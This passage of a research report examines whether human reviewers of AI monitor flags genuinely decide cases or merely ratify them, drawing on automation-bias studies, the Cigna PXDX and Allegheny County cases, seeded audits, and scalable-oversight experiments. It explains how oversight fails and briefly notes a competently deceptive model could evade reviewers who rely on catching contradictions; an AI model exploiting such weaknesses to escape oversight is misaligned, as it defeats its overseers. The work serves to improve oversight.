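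An AI's output also affects how reviewers divide their time. In the German screening study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those that triggered an alert. Some of that difference must come from how easy the images were to read, but the tag was visible in the worklist before the radiologist opened the exam.

### Incentives

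Reviewers usually risk more blame for dismissing a flag that proves right than for upholding one that proves wrong. After a wrong dismissal, the log shows that a named person overruled the monitor's warning, whereas a reviewer who upheld a wrong flag can say they followed the system.

Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the flag is right, D the blame they expect for dismissing a right flag, and U the blame they expect for upholding a wrong one. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame dismisses the flag only if q × D is less than (1 − q) × U, which means:

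q < U ÷ (U + D)

When D and U are equal, the reviewer dismisses any flag that is more likely wrong than right. When D is nine times U, they dismiss a flag only if they are more than 90% sure it is wrong. Such a reviewer might read every file closely and still uphold a flag they think is probably wrong.

D can exceed U even if managers regard both mistakes as equally serious, because one may come to light more often than the other. If half of wrongly dismissed flags surface but only 5% of wrongly upheld ones do, D is ten times U. For account bans, the banned user is the main person who can expose a wrongly upheld flag, and most banned users don't appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received appeals equal in number to about 3.5% of its bans.

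Barot similarly argues that when an organisation attributes a decision to the algorithm, diverging from it looks risky to the person who does so. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that human oversight lets agencies and vendors shift accountability for an algorithm's harms onto front-line staff. Those staff usually can't improve the algorithm, so agreeing with it may be their best protection. Neither work measures how much the prospect of blame changes reviewers' verdicts, and the evidence for this mechanism is thinner than for selection or workload.

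Expecting blame can also make people less willing to follow a machine. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, with 2,854 participants in total, about whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants saw a score and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, the source made no significant difference. In the third, the participants were civil servants, who were less likely to follow the algorithm than the human. The researchers link this to a scandal that had just broken over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm to pick out claimants for scrutiny. Officials could by then expect criticism for following an algorithm.

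Those experiments compare two sources of advice, so they don't show how often people follow wrong advice from either. But they suggest that whether people are pushed toward accepting advice or dismissing it depends on recent history. A reviewer who would have to halt an expensive training run because of a flag may likewise fear a false alarm more than a miss, and so dismiss too many flags.

### Rational deference

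Even a reviewer with plenty of time, a full file and no fear of blame may have good reason to uphold every flag. Let p be the monitor's precision and r the reviewer's accuracy, the probability that their own reading of a flagged case is correct. Assume that r is the same for right and wrong flags, that the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's, and that upholding a wrong flag is as bad as overturning a right one.

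Now the reviewer reads a flagged case and concludes that it is harmless. Either the flag is right and the reviewer has misread the case, which has probability p(1 − r), or the flag is wrong and the reviewer has read it correctly, which has probability (1 − p)r. By Bayes' rule:

P(flag is right, given that the reading points the other way) = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

Overturning the flag makes sense only if this is below one half, so p(1 − r) must be less than (1 − p)r. The pr terms cancel, leaving p < r. The reviewer should therefore overturn a flag only if their accuracy is higher than the flag's precision.

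With a precision of 0.9 and a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, 1,000 flags divide as follows.

| | Right flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's reading agrees with the flag | 630 | 30 |
| Reviewer's reading points the other way | 270 | 70 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

Of the 340 flags the reviewer disagrees with, 270, or about 79%, are correct. Overturning all 340 would leave 300 mistakes, compared with 100 from upholding every flag. A diligent reviewer who understood these numbers would never override the monitor. Their error sensitivity would be zero, and the monitor's flags would in practice decide the outcome, even though the reviewer had read every case and reasoned correctly.

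Such a reviewer also has to know the monitor's precision, p, which can change. If p fell to 0.6, the reviewer's accuracy of 0.7 would exceed it and they should start overturning flags. They would privately disagree with 46% of flags, up from 34%, but might keep upholding them all unless someone told them that the monitor had got worse.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If acting on a wrong flag is more than about 3.9 times as bad as dismissing a correct one, the same reviewer should overturn the flag whenever they read the session as harmless. At the low precision of the million-session example, a flag is only about 16% likely to be right even when this reviewer's own reading supports it. The reviewer should therefore dismiss it unless missing a harmful session is more than five times as bad as acting on a harmless one.

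The assumption that the reviewer's accuracy, r, is constant is the least realistic, because some mistakes are obvious. Say the reviewer reads 200 of the 1,000 flagged cases with 98% accuracy and the other 800 with 63%. Their average is still 70%, but they are more accurate than the flag in the 200 clear cases. They should overturn about 23 flags there. About 20 of those flags would be wrong, so total mistakes would fall from 100 to 84. Rational deference can therefore explain a very low override rate, but not a rate of zero unless the queue contains no clear cases.

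The reviewer's judgment is not independent when the monitor frames the case. In this example, agreement between two independent readings raises the probability that the flag is right from 90% to about 95%. If the reviewer has merely absorbed the monitor's summary, their agreement leaves the probability at 90%, so an operator who counts the reviewer's signature as a second opinion will be too confident.

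There is some evidence that people are often less accurate than the AI they work with. Barot describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians chose psychiatric treatments for fictitious patients. They did about as well with a machine learning system's recommendations as without them, and worse than the system alone. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together. Where that holds, reviewers who overturn flags will tend to make the results worse, at least if the results are judged only by accuracy.

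### What happens when professionals receive wrong advice

The usual way to test for automation bias is to plant errors in an AI's output and see whether people catch them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly, with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

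| Readers | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made a case look more serious than it was, the equivalent of a false flag. The gaps in the table probably overstate the harm, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, and so include whatever help the right suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and that the figures don't carry over directly to practice. Radiologists who had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row also had some reason to trust the next one, so part of the effect may be rational deference.

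People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The scores cover all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was probably larger.

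The trial by Jabbour and colleagues has the advantage of a baseline without AI. For conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time unaided and 50% when they saw its predictions. Unnecessary treatment rose from 40% to 55%, and missed treatment from 31% to 41%. Accuracy fell by 10 points among physicians and 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, though the study was too small to test that difference properly.

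Other experiments found less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and West Point military cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job.

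None of these experiments closely resembles the work of a trained team that reviews the same monitor's flags every day. Participants judged a few dozen cases at most, usually alone and without real consequences, and the AI was often wrong on a third to a half of them. A team that sees one wrong flag in a hundred might become much less alert. It might also learn where the monitor tends to fail, which participants in a short experiment don't have time to do. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 12 points among those who had not. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with the tools may not explain the difference.

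The German screening programme comes closer, with 119 radiologists working over about 20 months. Its AI raised an alert only after a radiologist had judged an exam unsuspicious, then prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the rest, so they were clearly not approving everything. But a woman whose alert is rejected often gets no further tests, so it is hard to know how many rejections were correct, and nobody can calculate error sensitivity without that number. The radiologists had also committed to a view before they saw the alert, whereas the reviewer of an AI monitor normally starts from the flag.

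## Evidence that reviewers are deciding and not ratifying

Most operators already have some evidence about their reviewers, such as signatures, override counts and timestamps, but these records can look much the same whether reviewers decide cases or ratify flags. Getting stronger evidence requires changing what reviewers see and checking whether their verdicts change.

### Policies and signatures

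The weakest evidence is a written policy that makes a person the decision-maker, plus that person's signature on each case. The policy shows only who had formal authority, and someone using that person's account could have signed and closed the case without reading it.

According to the law firm DLA Piper, an oversight checklist from the EDPS includes trained users, logs, performance indicators, appeal mechanisms and the authority to disregard an automated output. An organisation without these probably has no meaningful review, but reviewers can still ratify flags when all of them are in place. Green found that 20 of the 41 policies in his survey restrict "solely" automated decisions, and a human signature can make a decision appear to fall outside that restriction. He also found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that human oversight works.

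In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers formally made the final decision, but the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS recommends presuming that a process is automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Under that presumption, a policy and signatures would not be enough to show that people are deciding.

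### Override rates

Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third of people were put in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes, and nobody could appeal. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, the software calculated a profile, and the counsellor could then change it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. These figures are compatible because there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so 0.58% comes to between one and two changes each.

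Counsellors overrode 0.58% of the profiles. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most 5.8% of the wrong ones. But the override rate comes without an independent measure of the error rate, so it could also be low because the algorithm was very accurate.

The software also discouraged changes. Counsellors had to type a justification for each one, and an on-screen warning said that the system registered it. They could influence the result less visibly through how they put each question and which standard answer they ticked. For example, the list of 22 reasons for difficulty in finding work did not include homelessness. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead, and some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska,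 2022) similarly describes staff working around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

The override rate therefore understated how much counsellors influenced the outcome, though their influence did not always benefit the applicant. The rate also averaged across counsellors who used the tool very differently. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), many staff treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. The government withdrew the tool in 2019 after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, 2025).

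People reviewing an AI monitor's flags could use similar workarounds, such as closing an unconvincing flag as a duplicate. Counting clicks on "dismiss" would miss these workarounds, so an auditor should compare the monitor's original output with the final outcome of each case.

### Time per case

The US health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to flag claims where a test or procedure wasn't on the company's list for the patient's diagnosis. PXDX only matched codes, so it was much simpler than an AI monitor, but the division of labour was the same. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials. ProPublica obtained internal records showing that they denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials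 in 10 seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. A person who reads 240 words a minute gets through about five words in 1.2 seconds. Cigna's dashboards listed a handling time of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance, according to a later investigation republished by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation. At that rate, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours. Some of the company's doctors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job.

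Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of a proposed class action over PXDX go ahead, as Bloomberg Government reports in *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in that court in August says Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a timetable under which they would still be arguing in March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action.

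If the timings are right, the list decided those claims, not the doctors. The timings don't show how many denials were wrong, since the list may often have been correct. Appeals wouldn't show this either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

The time spent on a flag can show that a review was too short to be real, but not that a real review took place. The reviewer may have left the file open during lunch, or read it carefully and then deferred to the monitor anyway. An average of about three minutes could mean three minutes on every flag, or half a minute on nine flags and 25 minutes on the tenth, so the whole distribution is more informative, as is whether the reviewer opened the original session. Measuring reviewers' speed can also change how they work. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared, which probably discouraged them from slowing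 down.

### Written reasons

A reviewer who writes "agree with the monitor" gives no more evidence of a decision than a signature would. A reason that cites a fact missing from the monitor's summary is better evidence, because the reviewer must have found that fact elsewhere. An auditor can take a random sample of closed cases and check whether each fact in the written reason appears in the summary, only in the original file, or in neither. The sample has to include upheld flags, which are the cases that matter most. If a tool requires reasons only for overrides, as the Polish software did, the log contains no reasons for upheld flags.

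Even a specific reason can be a poor one. Cigna denied a claim for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no previously documented deficiency. Somebody had apparently looked at the records this time, but the patient could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. An independent reviewer later found that the test had been medically necessary.

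A reviewer can also decide first and look for a supporting fact afterwards. If the review software includes a language model that drafts reasons, those reasons may include many details that the reviewer never read. An auditor would then need to know whether the reviewer or the model wrote them, as well as what they contain.

### Blind second readings

In a blind second reading, another reviewer judges the same case without seeing the flag, the score or the monitor's summary. The set of cases should include unflagged ones, because otherwise the second reviewer will know that the monitor flagged them all. The results estimate how often reviewers would have acted without the flag, and the exercise doesn't affect live decisions.

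If blind readers would act on nearly all the flagged cases that the original reviewers acted on, the content explains most of the outcomes. If they would act on only a few, the flag explains most of the outcomes, but it may have influenced reviewers legitimately by pointing them to evidence that a blind reader would miss. The auditor can check for this by showing blind readers the monitor's evidence afterwards and asking them to verify it.

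Agreement between two readers can look impressive for no good reason. Two people who each uphold 97% of flags at random will agree 94% of the time, because 0.97² + 0.03² is 0.942. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Observed agreement is 95%, but kappa is only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers with the same training may make the same mistakes, so even a high kappa doesn't show that they are right.

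### How airports plant false threats

Planted cases solve this problem because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. Airports routinely use them to test security officers, who look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether each bag is harmless or needs a further search. Real bombs and guns are so rare that an officer who cleared every bag would have a nearly perfect record.

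Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. The system projects a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat onto the image of a passenger's bag, and the officer judges the combined image during routine screening. Because the system added the threat, it can score the officer's response. It must then reveal that the threat was fictional so that nobody searches the bag for it. Many countries require airports to use these systems, which also help identify officers who miss too many threats. In the UK, operators install a set of fictional images listed in the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library*.

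An officer who stopped every bag would catch every planted threat, so the detection rate alone doesn't show how well an officer screens bags. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes, because an officer can be right or wrong both about bags with a threat and about bags without one. Error sensitivity also involves four outcomes, because a reviewer can be right or wrong both when the monitor is wrong and when it is right.

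To test whether reviewers ratify flags, an auditor has to plant harmless cases with convincing flags attached. This is the reverse of airport screening tests, which plant harmful items among mostly harmless bags.

### A seeded audit, step by step

The auditor first needs 100 flags known to be wrong but similar to the monitor's ordinary mistakes. Collecting them from ordinary harmless sessions would be slow, since at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it would take about 100,000 sessions. The auditor could instead reuse old flags that a full investigation has cleared, or ask staff to write harmless sessions that the monitor is likely to flag and keep the ones it does. The auditor also needs some flags known to be right, since error sensitivity depends on both kinds.

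Suppose the auditor mixes 100 wrong flags and 100 right ones into the normal queue over several weeks. Half of the wrong flags are obvious mistakes and half are subtle. At ten minutes a case, the reviewers spend about 33 hours on planted cases, with these results:

| Planted flags | Number | Overturned | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, obvious | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Wrong, subtle | 50 | 12 | 24% |
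| All wrong flags | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| Right flags | 100 | 4 | 4% |

Estimated error sensitivity is 0.62 − 0.04, or 0.58. If w is the share of wrong flags overturned and r the share of right ones, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √[w(1 − w) ÷ 100 + r(1 − r) ÷ 100]

This comes to about 0.10, so the true figure probably lies between 0.48 and 0.68. The reviewers are clearly not ratifying everything.

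But the 0.58 depends on the auditor's choice to make half of the wrong flags obvious. Error sensitivity is 0.96 for obvious mistakes and 0.20 (plus or minus about 0.12) for subtle ones. If nine in ten of the monitor's real mistakes are subtle, reviewers would overturn about 32% of wrong flags in the live queue, and error sensitivity there would be about 0.28. An auditor should report results for each type of mistake separately and weight them by how common each type is in real use, if that is known.

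Now suppose that reviewers overturn none of the 100 wrong flags. This doesn't prove that they never would. If they really overturned 3% of wrong flags, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller still. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3%. There is a convenient shortcut for results of zero:

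upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases tested

Error sensitivity can't exceed the rate at which reviewers overturn wrong flags, so it is also at most about 3%. If reviewers uphold nearly all the live flags, the monitor's flags are decisive in practice, at least for the kinds of mistake the auditor planted.

The calculation treats the 100 verdicts as independent, which they may not be. If ten reviewers each get ten planted flags, one careless reviewer can produce a cluster of failures, which makes the real margin wider. The audit also reveals little about any individual reviewer. Someone who overturns none of ten wrong flags might still overturn as many as 26% in the long run.

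### Sampling the unflagged cases

The same shortcut works for harmful cases the monitor misses, but the answer is much less useful because such cases are rare. In the million-session example, the monitor left 998,920 sessions unflagged, and 20 of them were harmful. Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of these unflagged sessions and finds nothing.

| Unflagged sessions read, none harmful | Upper limit on the harmful share | Harmful sessions that could remain | Reading time at ten minutes each |
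|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | about 20 | 25,000 hours |

A clean sample of 100 sessions is good evidence that reviewers aren't ratifying a monitor that misses harm on a massive scale, but almost no evidence about rare harms. A sample of 150,000 would contain three of the 20 harmful sessions on average, so reviewers would probably find at least one, but reviewing that many would take one person about 12 years.

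These limits also assume that the auditors recognise every harmful session in the sample. They may be less careful when they know that the monitor raised no flag, so it makes sense to plant some harmful sessions in the sample, much as airports plant fake threats in baggage screening. If the auditors find only 70% of the planted sessions, an otherwise clean sample of 3,000 gives a limit of about 0.14% instead of 0.1%.

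An auditor can find missed harmful sessions with less reading by sampling more heavily near the monitor's threshold. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed sessions are among the 10,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores. Reading 1,000 of those at random would uncover 1.5 harmful sessions on average, compared with 0.02 for a random 1,000 from all unflagged sessions. The auditor still needs to sample low-scoring sessions, because the monitor's worst failures may be harmful sessions that it scores as perfectly safe.

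### A fault in Allegheny County

The most direct way to test whether a flag determines the outcome is to change the flag and keep the rest of the case the same. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did roughly that.

In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children involved. The workers decided whether to send someone to investigate. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. It later emerged that the software had miscalculated some inputs, often returning zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores on some calls.

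*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels and at most 34% of the right ones, which gives an error sensitivity of at least 0.09.

Workers coped much better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations of underestimated calls led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the rest, so they seem to have picked out families with real problems. Workers also investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw.

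They did take the tool into account, however. After its introduction, the investigation rate for calls that met the correct threshold for the label rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) later found that decisions made by the tool alone would have been more racially disparate than the workers' decisions were.

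De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers could correct the scores because they had heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool existed. A reviewer who sees only a monitor's excerpts has none of these advantages, so the result may not apply there.

The fault was also not random. It affected calls whose inputs the software got wrong, and those families may have differed from others in ways that workers would have noticed anyway. The figure of "at least 0.09" also measures how workers responded to calculation errors, not how they respond to a correctly calculated score that is still a bad prediction about a child.

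### Hiding the score at random

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided the problem of non-random errors by running a randomized trial in a Colorado county where teams of social workers decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For 17 months, the software showed a risk score for some households, chosen at random, and hid it for others. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services and did not use the new allegation. Teams wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

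Access to the score changed which children teams investigated, but it didn't change the overall rate of investigation or lead teams to investigate more of the children with high scores. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries afterwards. The teams' notes suggest that they paid more attention to information the score didn't capture, such as recent changes in the family's circumstances.

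This is the strongest evidence in these cases that people were using an algorithm without ratifying it. It also measures whether oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which Gaube and colleagues regard as the real test. The statistical support is fairly modest, though. The combined index of hospital visits improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046, just under the conventional cutoff of 0.05). Hiding a score also doesn't test how reviewers would respond to a wrong one.

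An operator of an AI monitor could run a similar trial by sending 400 flagged cases to reviewers and hiding the flag on a random 200. In the earlier comparison, reviewers in both pipelines acted on 97% of flagged cases, but seeing the flag raised that rate by 7 percentage points in one pipeline and 87 in the other. The trial's margin of error would be about 5 points for either pipeline, small enough to distinguish them easily.

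### How the tests can fail

Reviewers may recognise planted cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artifacts or implausible scenarios. A planted AI session might stand out because the account has no history or the user writes too neatly. If reviewers recognise 30% of the planted wrong flags, overturn those and uphold every other flag, the measured overturn rate for wrong flags will be 30% when the true rate is zero. The auditor can check for this by asking reviewers afterwards to guess which cases were planted.

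An operator worried about a low override rate might set a quota for overrides. A reviewer who never opens a file can meet it by dismissing flags at random, as in Pipeline B. This raises the override rate but leaves error sensitivity at zero.

Altering live flags can hurt people, since a false flag could close a real user's account and a hidden one could leave a dangerous agent running. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it ethically infeasible to run a randomised trial of wrong scores in child welfare. Hiding correct scores was easier to justify in Colorado, because workers had always made these decisions without them and could still look up nearly all the same information. Where a mistake would be serious, a second reviewer who sees the flag can make the live decision, while the first reviewer's verdict is used only for the test.

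Some cases, such as ambiguous conversations, have no known answer. But a flag on one of them can still contain a plain factual error, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the session or an action taken by a different account. Auditors can plant such errors without knowing how the case should be decided, just as De-Arteaga and colleagues could identify miscalculated scores without knowing which children were at risk. Reviewers who miss these errors are unlikely to catch subtler ones, though catching them doesn't prove good judgement on the hard cases.

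| Result | What it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A policy names a reviewer, who signs every case | Someone had formal authority | Whether anyone read the cases |
| Reviewers override very few flags | If many flags are wrong, reviewers uphold most of the wrong ones | How many flags are wrong, and whether staff make corrections off the record |
| Reviewers spend about a second per case | Nobody read the files | How many outcomes were wrong |
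| Reasons cite facts missing from the summary | Someone or something consulted the file | Whether those facts affected the verdict |
| Blind readers would act on most of the same cases | The content explains most outcomes | Whether both readers share the same mistakes |
| Reviewers overturn none of 100 planted wrong flags | They overturn at most about 3% of such flags | How they handle other kinds of mistake |
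| A random 100 unflagged cases contain no harm | At most about 3% of unflagged cases are harmful | Almost everything about rare harms |
| Hiding flags at random barely changes verdicts | The flag has little effect on cases that reviewers see | What happens to cases they never see |

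## Scalable oversight: people who judge AI with AI help

Research on scalable oversight tests reviewers more directly than most live pipelines do, because researchers can pick questions with known answers and control what help reviewers get. In a typical setup, a model answers a question that the reviewer could not answer alone, such as a point of contract law. Another AI, or the same one, supplies a critique, an explanation or a verdict. The reviewer then rates the answer. The developer may use that rating to train the next version of the model, so a wrong rating can teach it to repeat the mistake.

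AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* describes the same arrangement and lists over-reliance as an open question. The question is whether people ignore AI help too often or follow it too readily, given how accurate it is. Here the AI's answer or verdict serves as the flag, which the reviewer can uphold or overturn.

### The test is whether people beat the AI

Comparing people who have AI help with people who don't can be misleading. Someone who would get 55% of answers right alone can reach 75% by copying a model that is right 75% of the time, without judging anything. A better test is whether the person with AI help gets more answers right than the AI alone.

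Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and d the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Then:

accuracy after review = p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × c

If an AI answers correctly with probability p, and reviewers correct a share c of its wrong answers but change a share d of its right answers to wrong ones, their final answers are more accurate than the AI's only if c ÷ d is greater than p ÷ (1 − p). When the AI is right 75% of the time, c must be more than three times d. When it is right 95% of the time, c must be more than 19 times d. On questions with two possible answers, c − d is the reviewer's error sensitivity.

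### Questioning a model that is right 75% of the time

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran this comparison with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose questions so that an OpenAI chat model, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Participants gave a first estimate, questioned the model as much as they liked without using the internet, and then gave a final estimate. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

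Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. Deferring to the model would have given them 75%. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81, so they did mostly come round to it. The published figures imply roughly these counts:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant right at the end | 473 | 72 | 545 |
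| Participant wrong at the end | 103 | 120 | 223 |
| Total | 576 | 192 | 768 |

Participants corrected 37.5% of the model's wrong answers but changed about 18% of its right answers to wrong ones. Their error sensitivity was about 0.20, which means they were not simply approving the model's answers. But the first rate was only about twice the second, and it needed to be three times as high for participants to match the model's accuracy.

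People spotted fewer errors than even the 72 corrections suggest. In 20 of those conversations, the model had switched to the right answer by itself. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, clicked the wrong option by mistake, already known the answer or broken the rules by using another source. In the other 40, about a fifth of the model's wrong answers, people caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues point out that catching contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

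Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others and were right more often when the model was wrong. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the other group, but the arguments did not significantly affect how much people improved. The result for cases where the model was wrong came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

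### Checking the answer online

People in the first experiment had little to check the model against. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, paid them at least $840 each, and had them answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

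The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. The list may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions would lead a non-expert somewhere useful. Another ten people researched the same questions without AI help and also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while the worst two scored 50% and 58%. This group was very small and not randomly assigned, but there's no sign that reading the AI's answer added anything to 20 minutes of searching.

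Researching GPT-4's answer online also made people more confident in it when it was wrong. If they had found and weighed good evidence, their confidence in wrong answers should have fallen on average. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer often comes with an explanation containing several true statements, and confirming those can feel like confirming the conclusion. Alternatively, the web may be misleading on the same questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. In either case, an operator could not treat a reviewer's greater confidence after research as evidence that the verdict was sound.

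The same bias could arise even if the reviewer never sees a verdict. The paper warns of an "implicit consultancy effect", in which people guess what a capable model would say before judging its claim. This is another reason to include unflagged cases in a blind second reading.

### Why an earlier experiment looked better

These results were less encouraging than those of an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic. In that experiment, people who could talk to a model scored higher than the model alone or people alone on both MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY, a test of comprehension of long texts. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which suggested that they were good at evaluating its answers.

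Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. These results fit a much simpler strategy, in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise accept what the model says.

That strategy can score higher than the person or the model alone, even if the person has no skill at judging AI. Suppose a model is right on 75% of two-answer questions. A person knows 20% of the answers for certain and can only guess at the rest, so they score 60% alone. If they answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest, they score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 80%. They correct a fifth of the model's errors, all on questions they already knew the answer to. Once the model has learned the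 facts the person knows, the person no longer improves on the model's score.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because they may have talked longer about harder questions, which they were also more likely to get wrong. The reanalysis also found no such pattern on QuALITY, where people still beat the model, so something else must explain at least part of the original gain. But the MMLU result is weaker evidence of good oversight than it first appeared, because scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers the reviewer doesn't know.

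### Showing evidence without a verdict

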